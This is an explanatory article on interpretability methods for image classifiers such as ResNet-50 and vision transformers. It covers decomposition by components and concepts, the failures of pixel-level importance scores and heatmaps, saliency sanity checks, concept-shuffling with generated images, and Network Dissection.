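# Explaining image models by components and concepts instead of pixels

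## Image models and what an explanation can divide

An image model is a neural network that takes a picture and computes something about it, most often what kind of object it shows. Hospitals and other safety-critical services use such networks, and people who depend on an output usually want to know how the network produced it. Explaining a prediction is fairly easy when the data is a table, because a column such as "age" or "income" means the same thing in every row, so a score for each column can show what drove the prediction. A photograph's raw numbers record the colours of single pixels, which have no such fixed meaning. An identical black pixel may belong to a zebra's stripe in one picture and to a car tyre in the next.

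Interpretability research studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces several threads of this research. One grew up with the large networks of the 2010s and aims to explain why a model made a particular decision. For images, it typically produces a heatmap of the image that shows how much each pixel or region supposedly matters. Another thread, mechanistic interpretability, examines a network's internal parts to explain how it solves a general class of problems. Vision researchers have also developed concept-based methods, which *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes as a shift from marking important regions to identifying the visual properties a network has learned.

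### One photograph, two networks

Suppose the photograph shows a zebra in long grass and measures 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the model receives 150,528 numbers. These form three grids, one for each color, called channels.

The older kind of image model is the convolutional network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a widely used family of them, which includes the fifty-layer ResNet-50. Its first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, here 7 by 7 for each of three colours, or 147 weights in total. The network places the grid over one corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. Then it shifts the grid two pixels and repeats. A full sweep produces a 112 by 112 map whose values are high wherever the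 pixels resemble the filter's pattern, perhaps an edge between a dark area and a light one. Each map is one channel of the layer's output, so the 64 filters produce 64 channels.

Later filters take those channels as input instead of colours, so they can respond to arrangements of edges, and the filters after them can respond to combinations of those arrangements. Between steps, the network replaces negative values with zero. Without this, the whole computation would be equivalent to one large weighted sum. Researchers use "neuron" loosely for any unit that produces one of these numbers, and in a convolutional network often for a whole channel.

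The grid shrinks from 56 by 56 positions after the first group of layers to 7 by 7 after the last, while the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048. Each of the 49 final positions therefore has a list of 2,048 numbers. Such a list is an activation, the term for any numbers a layer produces for an image or for one patch of it. ResNet-50 averages the 49 lists into one. For each of 1,000 classes, it then takes a weighted sum of that list and adds a constant to get the class's logit. Finally, the softmax function turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities.

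The vision transformer, or ViT, processes an image as patches instead of sliding filters across it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the design behind large language models, to these patches. The model cuts a photograph of height H and width W into squares of side P, which makes N = HW/P² patches. With 16-pixel squares, the zebra photograph becomes 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in the base-size model), and the model adds a second learned list to it that encodes the patch's position. The sequence also includes a list called the class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final state represents the whole image.

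These 197 lists pass through 12 layers, each with an attention step followed by a small neural network. In the attention step, 12 attention heads work in parallel. For each list, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" computed from every list. Lists whose keys match the query better get more weight, and the head uses these weights to average the lists' contents. A patch on the zebra's flank can therefore take in information from the mane or the grass in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only neighbouring pixels. The small network, which has 3,072 neurons, then processes each list separately.

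Both steps add their result to the list that came in. By the end, the class token is the sum of its starting value and the contributions of all the attention and neuron steps, and each attention step is itself a sum over heads. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) concludes that a transformer's final representation therefore splits into contributions from individual components. Only a rescaling and a weighted sum are then needed to turn that total into the logits. ResNet-50 also adds each block's result to its input, but it then sets negative totals to zero, so the contributions do not separate as cleanly.

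### ImageNet and the models that recur

Most experiments on explaining image models use ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's standard benchmark was built from photographs on Flickr and other search engines. People gave each photograph one label out of 1,000 categories. The usual version has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, out of about 14 million in the full collection. The labels name whole objects such as "zebra" but not features such as stripes or hooves, so a network trained on them learns about stripes only as a way to predict the class.

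ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the base-size ViT with 16-pixel patches, are the usual examples of classifiers trained on such labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs to place each image close to its own text in a shared space. The similarity between the zebra photograph and a phrase naming a zebra then serves as the logit. Using this method, CLIP matched ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million training images. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers on 142 million images with neither labels nor text. In its successor, *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to 6.7 billion parameters and a collection that includes 1,689 million curated web images, and added a training stage that keeps the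 activations of individual patches distinct. The DINO models produce only activations, so researchers who want logits train a linear layer on top.

### The form of an explanation by decomposition

To explain an output by decomposition, a researcher decides which units to use, what score to give each one, and how the scores combine into the output. The commonest rule of combination is a sum:

output ≈ b + s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

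Here b is a constant and sᵢ is the score of unit i for the given photograph. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, score a network's components this way to predict the effect of an ablation, which overwrites chosen components, for instance with zeros. The predicted output is b plus the scores of the components left intact. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, earlier used the same formula for regions of an image. Their method, LIME, greys out random sets of regions, records the model's output each time and fits a weight to each region. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that methods for scoring input features, training examples and internal components differ mainly in what they score, since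 they all use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations.

The explanation can also depend on which output is chosen. One option is the zebra logit. Shah and colleagues use a margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, which is positive only when the model classifies the image correctly. Long grass might raise the zebra and gazelle logits by similar amounts, so it would score high on the zebra logit but close to zero on the margin.

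In most of a network, additivity is an assumption that may not hold, because the layers contain thresholds and interactions. It holds exactly at the last layer of ResNet-50, so that layer is the easiest place to see how the choice of unit affects an explanation.

### Three ways to divide a zebra

Write Aₚⱼ for the value of channel j at position p in the final 7 by 7 grid, and wⱼ for the weight that links channel j to the class "zebra". Then

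zebra logit = b + (1/49) Σₚ Σⱼ wⱼAₚⱼ

The double sum has 49 × 2,048 = 100,352 terms, and nothing in the arithmetic dictates how to group them.

Grouping by position gives 49 scores, one for each cell of a coarse grid laid over the photograph. Each score corresponds only roughly to a part of the input, because each position draws on a wide area of the picture. Other methods divide the input more directly. Many heatmaps use the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel, which is a problem because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. LIME uses super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. A high score on the zebra's flank shows where the evidence is, but not whether it is the stripes, the curve of the belly or the contrast with the grass. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023)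 calls this the difference between "where" and "what" information. Some properties have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the presence or absence of any one region does not account for the tone.

Grouping by channel gives 2,048 scores for parts of the network. Shah and colleagues count 22,720 filters in all of ResNet-50. In ViT-B/16, they treat each row of a weight matrix as a component, which gives 82,944 components, whereas the model has only 144 attention heads. Some of these parts correspond to recognisable properties. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* cites findings that heads in CLIP specialise in shape, location, colour or letters. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that a network's architecture offers natural units in general, because single neurons and heads often respond to several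 unrelated things.

A third grouping uses directions in activation space instead of the network's own parts. The activation at one position is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and any direction in that space can serve as a unit. A single channel is the direction along one axis. Suppose a handful of vectors v₁, v₂ and so on stand for concepts such as stripes, and a weighted sum of them approximates each activation: Aₚ ≈ Σᵢ uₚᵢvᵢ. Fel and colleagues show that several methods for finding concepts share this form. Substituting it into the formula above gives concept i a score of ūᵢ × (w · vᵢ), where ūᵢ is the average of the coefficients uₚᵢ over the 49 positions. The first factor measures how much of the concept the photograph contains, and the second measures how strongly the zebra class weights that direction. For example, if the average stripe coefficient were 3 and the class weight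 were 2, the method would attribute 6 points of the logit to stripes.

An algorithm can find such directions, or people can choose them. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) chose a direction for stripes. They gathered pictures of striped things, found the direction in activation space that separates them from random pictures, and measured how the zebra logit changes when an activation moves slightly in that direction. As expected, stripes affected the zebra logit, and *FastCAV* (2025) reached the same result with a faster way of computing the direction. These sensitivities do not add up to the logit. Each concept is tested separately, and the explanation has no rule for combining the results.

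The main theoretical reason to prefer directions to neurons is the linear representation hypothesis. As *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states it, a model contains many more features than neurons and stores them as nearly perpendicular directions. If so, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Even if the hypothesis holds, the directions an algorithm finds may not correspond to anything people have a word for. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish concepts that humans define, such as a bird's beak, from clusters of similar samples that emerge from the network and may or may not resemble a human idea.

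### Faithfulness and interpretability

Any of these divisions can go wrong in two independent ways: the scores may misdescribe the computation, or the units may mean nothing to the person reading them. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Interpretability is how well people understand its parts. Ribeiro and colleagues built the tension between them into LIME, which looks for the explanation g that minimises

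L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g imitates the model f on altered versions of the photograph x, with πₓ giving more weight to versions close to the original. The second measures how complicated g is, for example by counting the regions with a non-zero weight. An explanation that uses more regions can usually imitate the model better, but it is harder to understand.

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being interpretable to people. Shah and colleagues observe that a network's computation graph, the full record of its operations, correctly describes how components produce an output but doesn't help anyone understand the model. Similarly, scores for all 22,720 filters of ResNet-50 might predict the effect of every ablation and still be too much for a person to understand. The explanation "it has stripes" is easy to understand but may be unfaithful, since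 it would read the same if the network had relied on the grass. Because evidence of one property is not evidence of the other, testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model, and testing interpretability requires experiments with people.

### One image or a whole class

Explanations also differ in how many photographs they cover. A local explanation, such as a heatmap, accounts for the model's output on one image, while a global explanation accounts for its treatment of a whole class. Kim and colleagues give the example of heatmaps for two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. To judge well from heatmaps how much ears matter to the class "cat", a reader would have to inspect a great many pictures by hand. Their method computes the model's sensitivity to a concept for every image of the class and reports the fraction of images in which it is positive. A stripe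 score of 0.9 would mean that a small push towards stripes raises the zebra logit in nine out of ten zebra photographs.

Such a class-wide score does not show which features mattered in any one photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. For example, Fel and colleagues scored concepts image by image and grouped photographs that a model had classified on similar grounds. The espresso class fell into several groups. In the largest, the decision depended on the coffee in the cup, while in others it depended on foam, latte art or the handle of the cup. A single score for the handle across the class would be too low for the photographs where the decision depended on it and too high for the rest.

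## Why correlation and importance scores for single pixels fail

Statisticians use several standard scores for the columns of a table, and the same formulas can be applied to pixels without modification. A table of four flats shows what each score measures.

### Four scores for a column

| Flat | Rooms | Balcony | Monthly rent (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 400 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 600 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 800 |
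| D | 3 | 1 | 1,000 |

The marginal correlation compares one column with the outcome and ignores the rest. It runs from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.89 between rooms and rent, and 0.45 between balcony and rent.

A regression weight comes from a model that uses all the columns together. The formula rent = 200 + 200 × rooms + 200 × balcony fits the four flats exactly. Both weights are 200, so an extra room or a balcony adds €200 to the rent when the other feature stays the same.

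Permutation importance measures how much a trained model depends on a column. *DEPICT* (Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as shuffling one column among the rows, leaving the others alone, and recording how far the model's performance drops, averaged over many shuffles. The rent formula makes no errors on the original table. Shuffling the rooms column gives half the flats, on average, the wrong number of rooms. Their predicted rents are then off by €400, so the mean error rises to €200. Shuffling the balcony column instead raises the mean error to only €100.

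The Shapley value divides a single prediction among the columns. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) defines it as a feature's average marginal contribution, which is the change in output when the feature joins a set of other features, averaged over all possible sets. Flat D has a predicted rent of €1,000, against an average of €700. The prediction is €900 if we know only that the flat has three rooms and average over the balcony column, and €800 if we know only about the balcony. The rooms therefore add €200 whether they come first (700 to 900) or second (800 to 1,000), and the balcony adds €100 either way. The two values sum to the €300 difference between flat D and the average.

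### A lit row or a lit column

Suppose each image is 8 by 8 pixels and dark except for one fully lit row or column. A coin toss decides which, the position is random, and the label is "row" or "column". Every pixel belongs to one of eight rows and one of eight columns, so it is lit in an eighth of the row images and an eighth of the column images. Its correlation with the label is therefore exactly zero. A least-squares regression on all 64 pixels can do no better than predict the same value for every image, so setting every pixel's weight to zero fits as well as any other choice.

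Yet a simple classifier can label every image correctly by comparing the number of lit pixel pairs that touch side by side with the number that touch one above the other. A lit row has seven horizontal pairs and no vertical ones, and a lit column has the reverse. Shuffling one pixel's values among the images can darken a pixel in the lit row, which leaves at least five horizontal pairs, or light a pixel outside it, which creates at most one vertical pair. The classifier's answer never changes, so the permutation importance of every pixel is zero, even though the 64 pixels together determine the label.

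Shapley values do give the lit pixels nonzero scores in a single image. Let the classifier's score be the number of horizontal pairs minus the number of vertical pairs, and treat an absent pixel as dark. Each pair in a lit row adds one point only if both its pixels are present, so the two share the point equally. The six inner pixels of the row get 1 each and the two end pixels get 0.5 each, which sums to the score of 7. A lit column gives the same values with a minus sign. The heatmap therefore only reproduces the lit line. Over the whole set of images, the values of any pixel away from the border cancel out, which leaves those pixels with no class-wide score.

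### What makes pixels different from columns

A pixel's coordinates refer to a fixed place in the image, but the object that determines the label can be anywhere in it. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built a benchmark of 64 by 64 pixel images in which a classifier must tell a T-shaped block from an L-shaped one. They could average the importance maps of many images into one map for the task when each shape had a fixed position, but not when the shapes were moved and rotated at random, because then no fixed set of pixels mattered.

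Neighbouring pixels also carry much the same information. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, covered 80% of an image's pixels with an evenly spaced mask and found that predictive performance hardly changed. Almost any pixel in such an image is replaceable, so removing pixels one at a time can make them all look unimportant.

Often the information lies in a combination of pixels, and this can happen even when nothing moves. In another version of the benchmark, every image contains both shapes at fixed positions, each either brighter or darker than the background. The shapes match in one class, both bright or both dark, and differ in the other. Each shape is bright in half the images of each class, so no single pixel correlates with the label.

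Most of these scores also require altered images that are unlike any the model was trained on. A row with a gap in it never occurs among the 8 by 8 images, and a photograph with one pixel from another photograph, or with a grey square over the zebra's head, is just as artificial. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) call such modified pictures "outlier-like". They covered regions with a blurred copy of the same image to stay closer to real images. A change in the output may therefore be due partly to the unusual picture and not only to the missing pixels. The same problem arises when researchers delete concepts.

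The last obstacle is that exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features. *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera, 2022) calculates the number of subsets for a standard ImageNet input. The 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels give 2^50,176 subsets, a number with more than 15,000 digits, so researchers have to approximate the values.

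### Suppressor variables

A pixel can also receive a high score while carrying no information about the label at all. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal case with two inputs:

x₁ = s + d  and  x₂ = d

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal that determines the label and d is an unrelated disturbance. The correlation between x₂ and the label is zero. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so the best linear model gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1. Judged by the size of their weights, the two inputs look equally important. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to cancel noise in another input.

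Suppressors also occur in tabular data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. Sex may be unrelated to the disease, but a model that subtracts the sex-specific baseline diagnoses the disease more accurately. Clark, Wilming and Haufe suggest that part of a photograph's background can be a suppressor because it shows the general lighting, which a model can use to correct the brightness of the object. If a heatmap marked this background, a reader would wrongly suppose that it contained evidence for the class.

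*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how several methods behave on a problem with two inputs, one informative and one a suppressor, whose noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best classifier's weight on the suppressor is −c × s₁/s₂ times its weight on the informative input. For noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative input's. Permutation importance is also above zero for the suppressor whenever c differs from zero. Some heatmap methods have the same problem, because gradient-based scores for a linear model reduce to the weights themselves, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out.

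Whether a high score for x₂ is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to show. The model uses x₂ and would make more errors without it, so the score correctly describes the computation, but it is wrong about where the evidence for the label lies. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the label, whereas Jabbour and colleagues want to know only what the model relies on. Much of the dispute over heatmaps arises because readers want one of these questions answered and get an answer to the other.

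One fix is to replace each weight with the covariance between its input and the model's output. In the example, x₂ does not vary with s, so its score becomes zero. Gjølbye and colleagues adapted this to non-linear models by fitting a linear approximation around one image and measuring how the inputs vary with the approximation's output. In one test, LIME and plain gradients gave a suppressor substantial importance, but their method scored it near zero. The original, dataset-wide version still fails on the row-or-column images, because no pixel varies with the classifier's output and every score would be zero.

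### Where pixel scores work

Pixel scores make sense when each position has a stable meaning, much like a column in a data table. If the lit line were always either row 3 or column 5, the first pixel of row 3 would be lit in every row image and in no column image, so it would correlate perfectly with the label. Face photographs cropped so that the eyes always fall on the same pixels come close to this. So do registered medical scans, which software has warped onto a common template so that a given coordinate shows the same piece of anatomy in every patient.

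Alignment does not remove suppressors, though. The XAI-TRIS benchmark compared importance maps from sixteen methods with known correct answers. Smoothing the background noise so that nearby pixels varied together made the maps worse in most settings, including those with fixed shapes. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge-detection filter that does not use any model outperformed nearly all the methods when the shapes moved or when the label depended on a combination of shapes. The moving shapes stood out unusually clearly from their backgrounds, which helps an edge detector, so the methods may compare better with one on ordinary photographs.

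### Heatmaps from gradients, occlusion and regions

Researchers have tried to improve pixel scores while still scoring only the input pixels. The simplest heatmap shows the derivative of the class logit with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the logit would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Suppose the row-or-column classifier counts pairs by multiplying the brightness of neighbouring pixels. For a lit row, the derivative is 2 at the inner pixels, 1 at the ends and −1 at the dark pixels directly above and below the row, because lighting one would create a vertical pair.

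Derivatives describe only very small changes, which causes trouble in networks that replace negative values with zero. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* illustrates this with a unit that computes max(0, 1 − a − b). Once a + b exceeds 1, the output stays at zero and both derivatives vanish, although a and b are the reason the unit is off. Integrated gradients, a widely used correction, follows the image from a reference picture x̄, often plain black, to the actual picture x. It averages the derivative along the way and multiplies it by the total change in the pixel:

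scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

Here S is the logit, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the photograph. On the lit row, the formula gives 1 for the inner pixels and 0.5 for the ends. These are the Shapley values, computed without going through 2^64 subsets. The scores sum to the difference between the logits of the photograph and the reference, so they depend on the choice of reference. With a black reference, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets a score of zero however much the model depends on it.

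Other methods reduce the heatmap's noise or resolution. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image and averages their heatmaps. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer. It weights each channel by its average derivative, adds up the weighted channels at each position, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the photograph. In ResNet-50, the derivative of the zebra logit with respect to channel j is wⱼ/49 at every position, so the totals are the last layer's 49 position scores.

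Occlusion works without derivatives. A researcher covers part of the image, runs the model again and records the drop in the logit. Covering whole regions deals with some of the redundancy, because neighbouring pixels then disappear together. SHAP, like LIME, fits a score to each region from many such trials, but it weights the trials so that the results approximate Shapley values. For F regions, a trial that keeps k of them visible gets the weight

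(F − 1) / [C(F, k) × k × (F − k)]

where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions from F. With ten regions, a trial that shows one region counts 70 times as much as a trial that shows five, because trials near the extremes isolate a region's effect most clearly. Ten regions have only 1,024 subsets, so an exact answer is affordable. With fifty there are about 10^15, and SHAP has to sample.

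A classifier can also be built to use regions. Vandenhirtz and Vogt trained a network to select regions of similar pixels and a classifier to predict from those regions alone. At test time, the system adds regions until the classifier reaches a chosen level of certainty. The classifier cannot have used the contents of the hidden regions, whereas there is no such guarantee with a heatmap computed after the prediction. Khakzar and colleagues kept the original network and selected the neurons that contributed most to an output. They then scored pixels using the gradient through those neurons only, which improved the heatmaps.

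All these methods still give only "where" information. Suppose a second classifier subtracts the largest number of lit pixels in any column from the largest number in any row. Both this classifier and the pair counter give a lit row a score of 7, and their Shapley heatmaps are nearly the same. The pair counter's heatmap has 1s and halves along the row, while the other has 7/8 at every lit pixel. But if only every second pixel of the row is lit, there are no pairs to count, so the pair counter's score favors neither class, while the second classifier still outputs "row". The heatmaps of the original image give a reader little reason to expect this difference.

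The problem is worse with real photographs, because nobody knows the correct heatmap. *Saliency Maps* shows a picture of a dog beside a book, which a network classified as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the network used the wrong part of the picture. We cannot tell which from the heatmaps alone.

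### Do heatmaps depend on the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that a heatmap explaining a trained network should, at minimum, change when the network loses what it has learned. They took an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, replaced its weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the originals. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

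Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same heatmaps for the randomised network as for the trained one, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost at once.

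Several of the heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues used a network with a single filter to trace this to the convolution itself. The derivative at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding filter positions are active. The pattern of active positions is constant in a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges show up in the heatmap even when the filter's weights are random.

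Later work weakened the case for using the check to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed when the images combined several objects and only one object determined the label. Binder and colleagues proved that a heatmap of pure random noise scores almost ideally on the check's commonly used similarity measure, which therefore favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. They also showed that randomising a layer can leave much of a network's behaviour intact, in which case a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. In ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomisation still resembled each other, partly because skip connections carry activations past the randomised layer. In their occlusion tests, guided backpropagation matched the model's behaviour better than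 plain gradients did. Passing the 2018 check shows that a method depends on the weights in some way, but does not show that it marks the right features.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a more direct experiment, in which they trained networks to learn different things and compared their heatmaps. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the training data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In a balanced version, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it was no help in telling them apart. A third version had no watermarks. The team trained convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

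The networks did learn different things. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, where 0.5 is chance. Networks trained with the watermark as a clue reached 0.92 on similar test data but only 0.79 when the watermark was balanced between the classes. Networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on every test set.

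The heatmaps showed little of this difference. For five methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when the test picture had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, whichever data the network had trained on. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, compared with 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had been a clue or balanced in training. Comparing all three kinds of training raised the share explained by training to 8% to 31%, but mainly because the heatmaps gave the watermark the most importance for networks that had never seen one.

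Brightness seems to account for much of the effect. When the researchers reversed the colour coding, so that larger numbers stood for darker pixels, the pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same. But the SHAP variant now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. So did one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score back through the network layer by layer. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. These methods all multiply by the pixel's value in some form, which favours bright areas.

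The result is strong evidence against using these heatmaps to discover that a network has learned a shortcut, but weaker evidence against heatmaps in general. The study used one type of convolutional network with default settings and did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or plain gradients. It also dropped the signs of the scores, which were the part most sensitive to the weights in the 2018 experiments. And it is correct for a heatmap to give an unfamiliar watermark some importance, because the watermark did affect the outputs of networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half the pictures had one.

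### Shuffling concepts by generating new images

For the row-or-column images, shuffling a table's column would correspond to shuffling the words "row" and "column" among the images and redrawing each one to match. The pair counter's accuracy would then fall from 100% to about 50%, so the score would reflect what the classifier uses.

DEPICT applies this idea to photographs. Jabbour and colleagues start with captions that list the concepts in each test image, such as "2 person, 1 couch". They use a diffusion model, which generates pictures from text, to make a new test set from these captions, and measure the classifier's performance on it. Then they shuffle one concept among the captions, such as the presence of a couch, generate new pictures and measure performance again. The concept's importance is the drop in performance, averaged over many shuffles. Because both measurements use generated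 pictures, a general difference between generated and real photographs does not count as importance.

The score is valid only if the classifier performs about as well on generated pictures as on real ones, and if shuffling one concept leaves the others unchanged. The researchers tested both conditions, using a separate network to recognise the concepts in the generated pictures. They explained concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts first and compute the class from those, because the weights on the concepts give their true importances. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and these true importances.

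| Classifiers | DEPICT | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classifiers of coloured shapes | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 15 scene classifiers, each trained to rely on one object | 0.73 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 6 scene classifiers free to use any objects | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

DEPICT did best in all three settings, but its lead is uncertain in the one closest to ordinary use. For the six unrestricted scene classifiers, the 95% interval around its score of 0.35 runs from −0.05 to 0.66, and the generated pictures were good enough for only three of the six. The comparison also puts the heatmap methods at a disadvantage because it ranks concepts by how well each heatmap overlaps with the outline of each object. A heatmap that correctly marks only the decisive part of a couch overlaps poorly with the whole couch.

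Jabbour and colleagues trained three networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays in data where a patient's age, sex or body mass index predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Age, like a sepia tone, has no single location that a heatmap could mark. Shuffling the relevant attribute in the text used to generate X-rays lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.59 for age, from 1.00 to 0.53 for sex and from 0.97 to 0.70 for body mass index. The shuffles also changed how well the concept-recognising network detected lung opacity and lung lesions in the generated X-rays, so part of each drop may come from changes in those findings.

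## What individual neurons and filters respond to

DEPICT measures how much a classifier depends on a concept without examining the network's parts. The simplest way to examine those parts is to find which images activate each neuron or filter.

Researchers can largely tell what a first-layer filter responds to by displaying its weights as a small colour picture. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* examines a 2014 ImageNet classifier on which much of this research relies. Most of its first-layer filters are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. The Gabor filters usually come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, so one filter detects edges at positions where the other does not. Deeper filters take dozens or hundreds of channels as input, so their weights don't form a recognisable picture, and researchers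 have to study how the filters respond to images.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this into an automatic measurement. They assembled 63,305 images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly by outlining them.

They ran all the images through a network and recorded every value of one channel. The top 0.5% of those values set the channel's threshold. They then stretched the channel's map to the size of each image and kept the area above the threshold, which gives a mask of where the unit is strongly active. Finally, they compared the masks of unit k with the labelled areas of each concept c:

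IoU(k, c) = (total area in both) / (total area in either)

This ratio is the intersection over union, where the intersection and the union are each summed across the whole set of images. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest ratio, if that ratio exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit's masks cover 1 million pixels, the striped areas cover 3 million, and 0.4 million pixels belong to both. The ratio is 0.4/3.6 = 0.11, which is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit counts as a stripe detector even though 60% of its strong activity falls outside the stripes. At the cut-off itself, about 85% could fall outside. But a much higher cut-off would exclude good detectors of large things. If the same masks lay entirely within a concept that covers 20 million pixels, the ratio would still be only 0.05.

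The early layers responded mainly to colours and textures, and detectors for objects and parts became more common in the later ones. In a 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues examined the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes and found detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

The 2017 study also compared single channels with random directions in a layer's activations. The researchers randomly rotated the activations, which preserves all the information but makes each axis a mixture of the old channels. Far fewer concepts had a detector after the rotation. Channels therefore match human concepts better than random directions do, though a well-chosen direction might match them better still.

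The method can only return names from its list. The list has no entry for curves bulging to the left, so a unit that detects them is left unnamed or is named after an object that often has such a curve. The threshold also discards 99.5% of the unit's values, so a weaker response to something else would not show up.

### Top images, synthetic images and curve detectors

Without a list of concepts, a researcher can look at the images that activate a unit most. These images show real things, but they don't show which property activates the unit. If a unit's top images are all dogs on lawns, it may detect dogs, fur or grass.

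Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. An algorithm starts from random noise, computes the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation. Without constraints, this tends to produce fine static that activates the unit but shows nothing recognisable. Researchers therefore shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns robust to such changes can build up. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) introduced a variant called MACO, which fixes the amounts of coarse and fine detail at their average in real photographs and optimises only where the detail goes.

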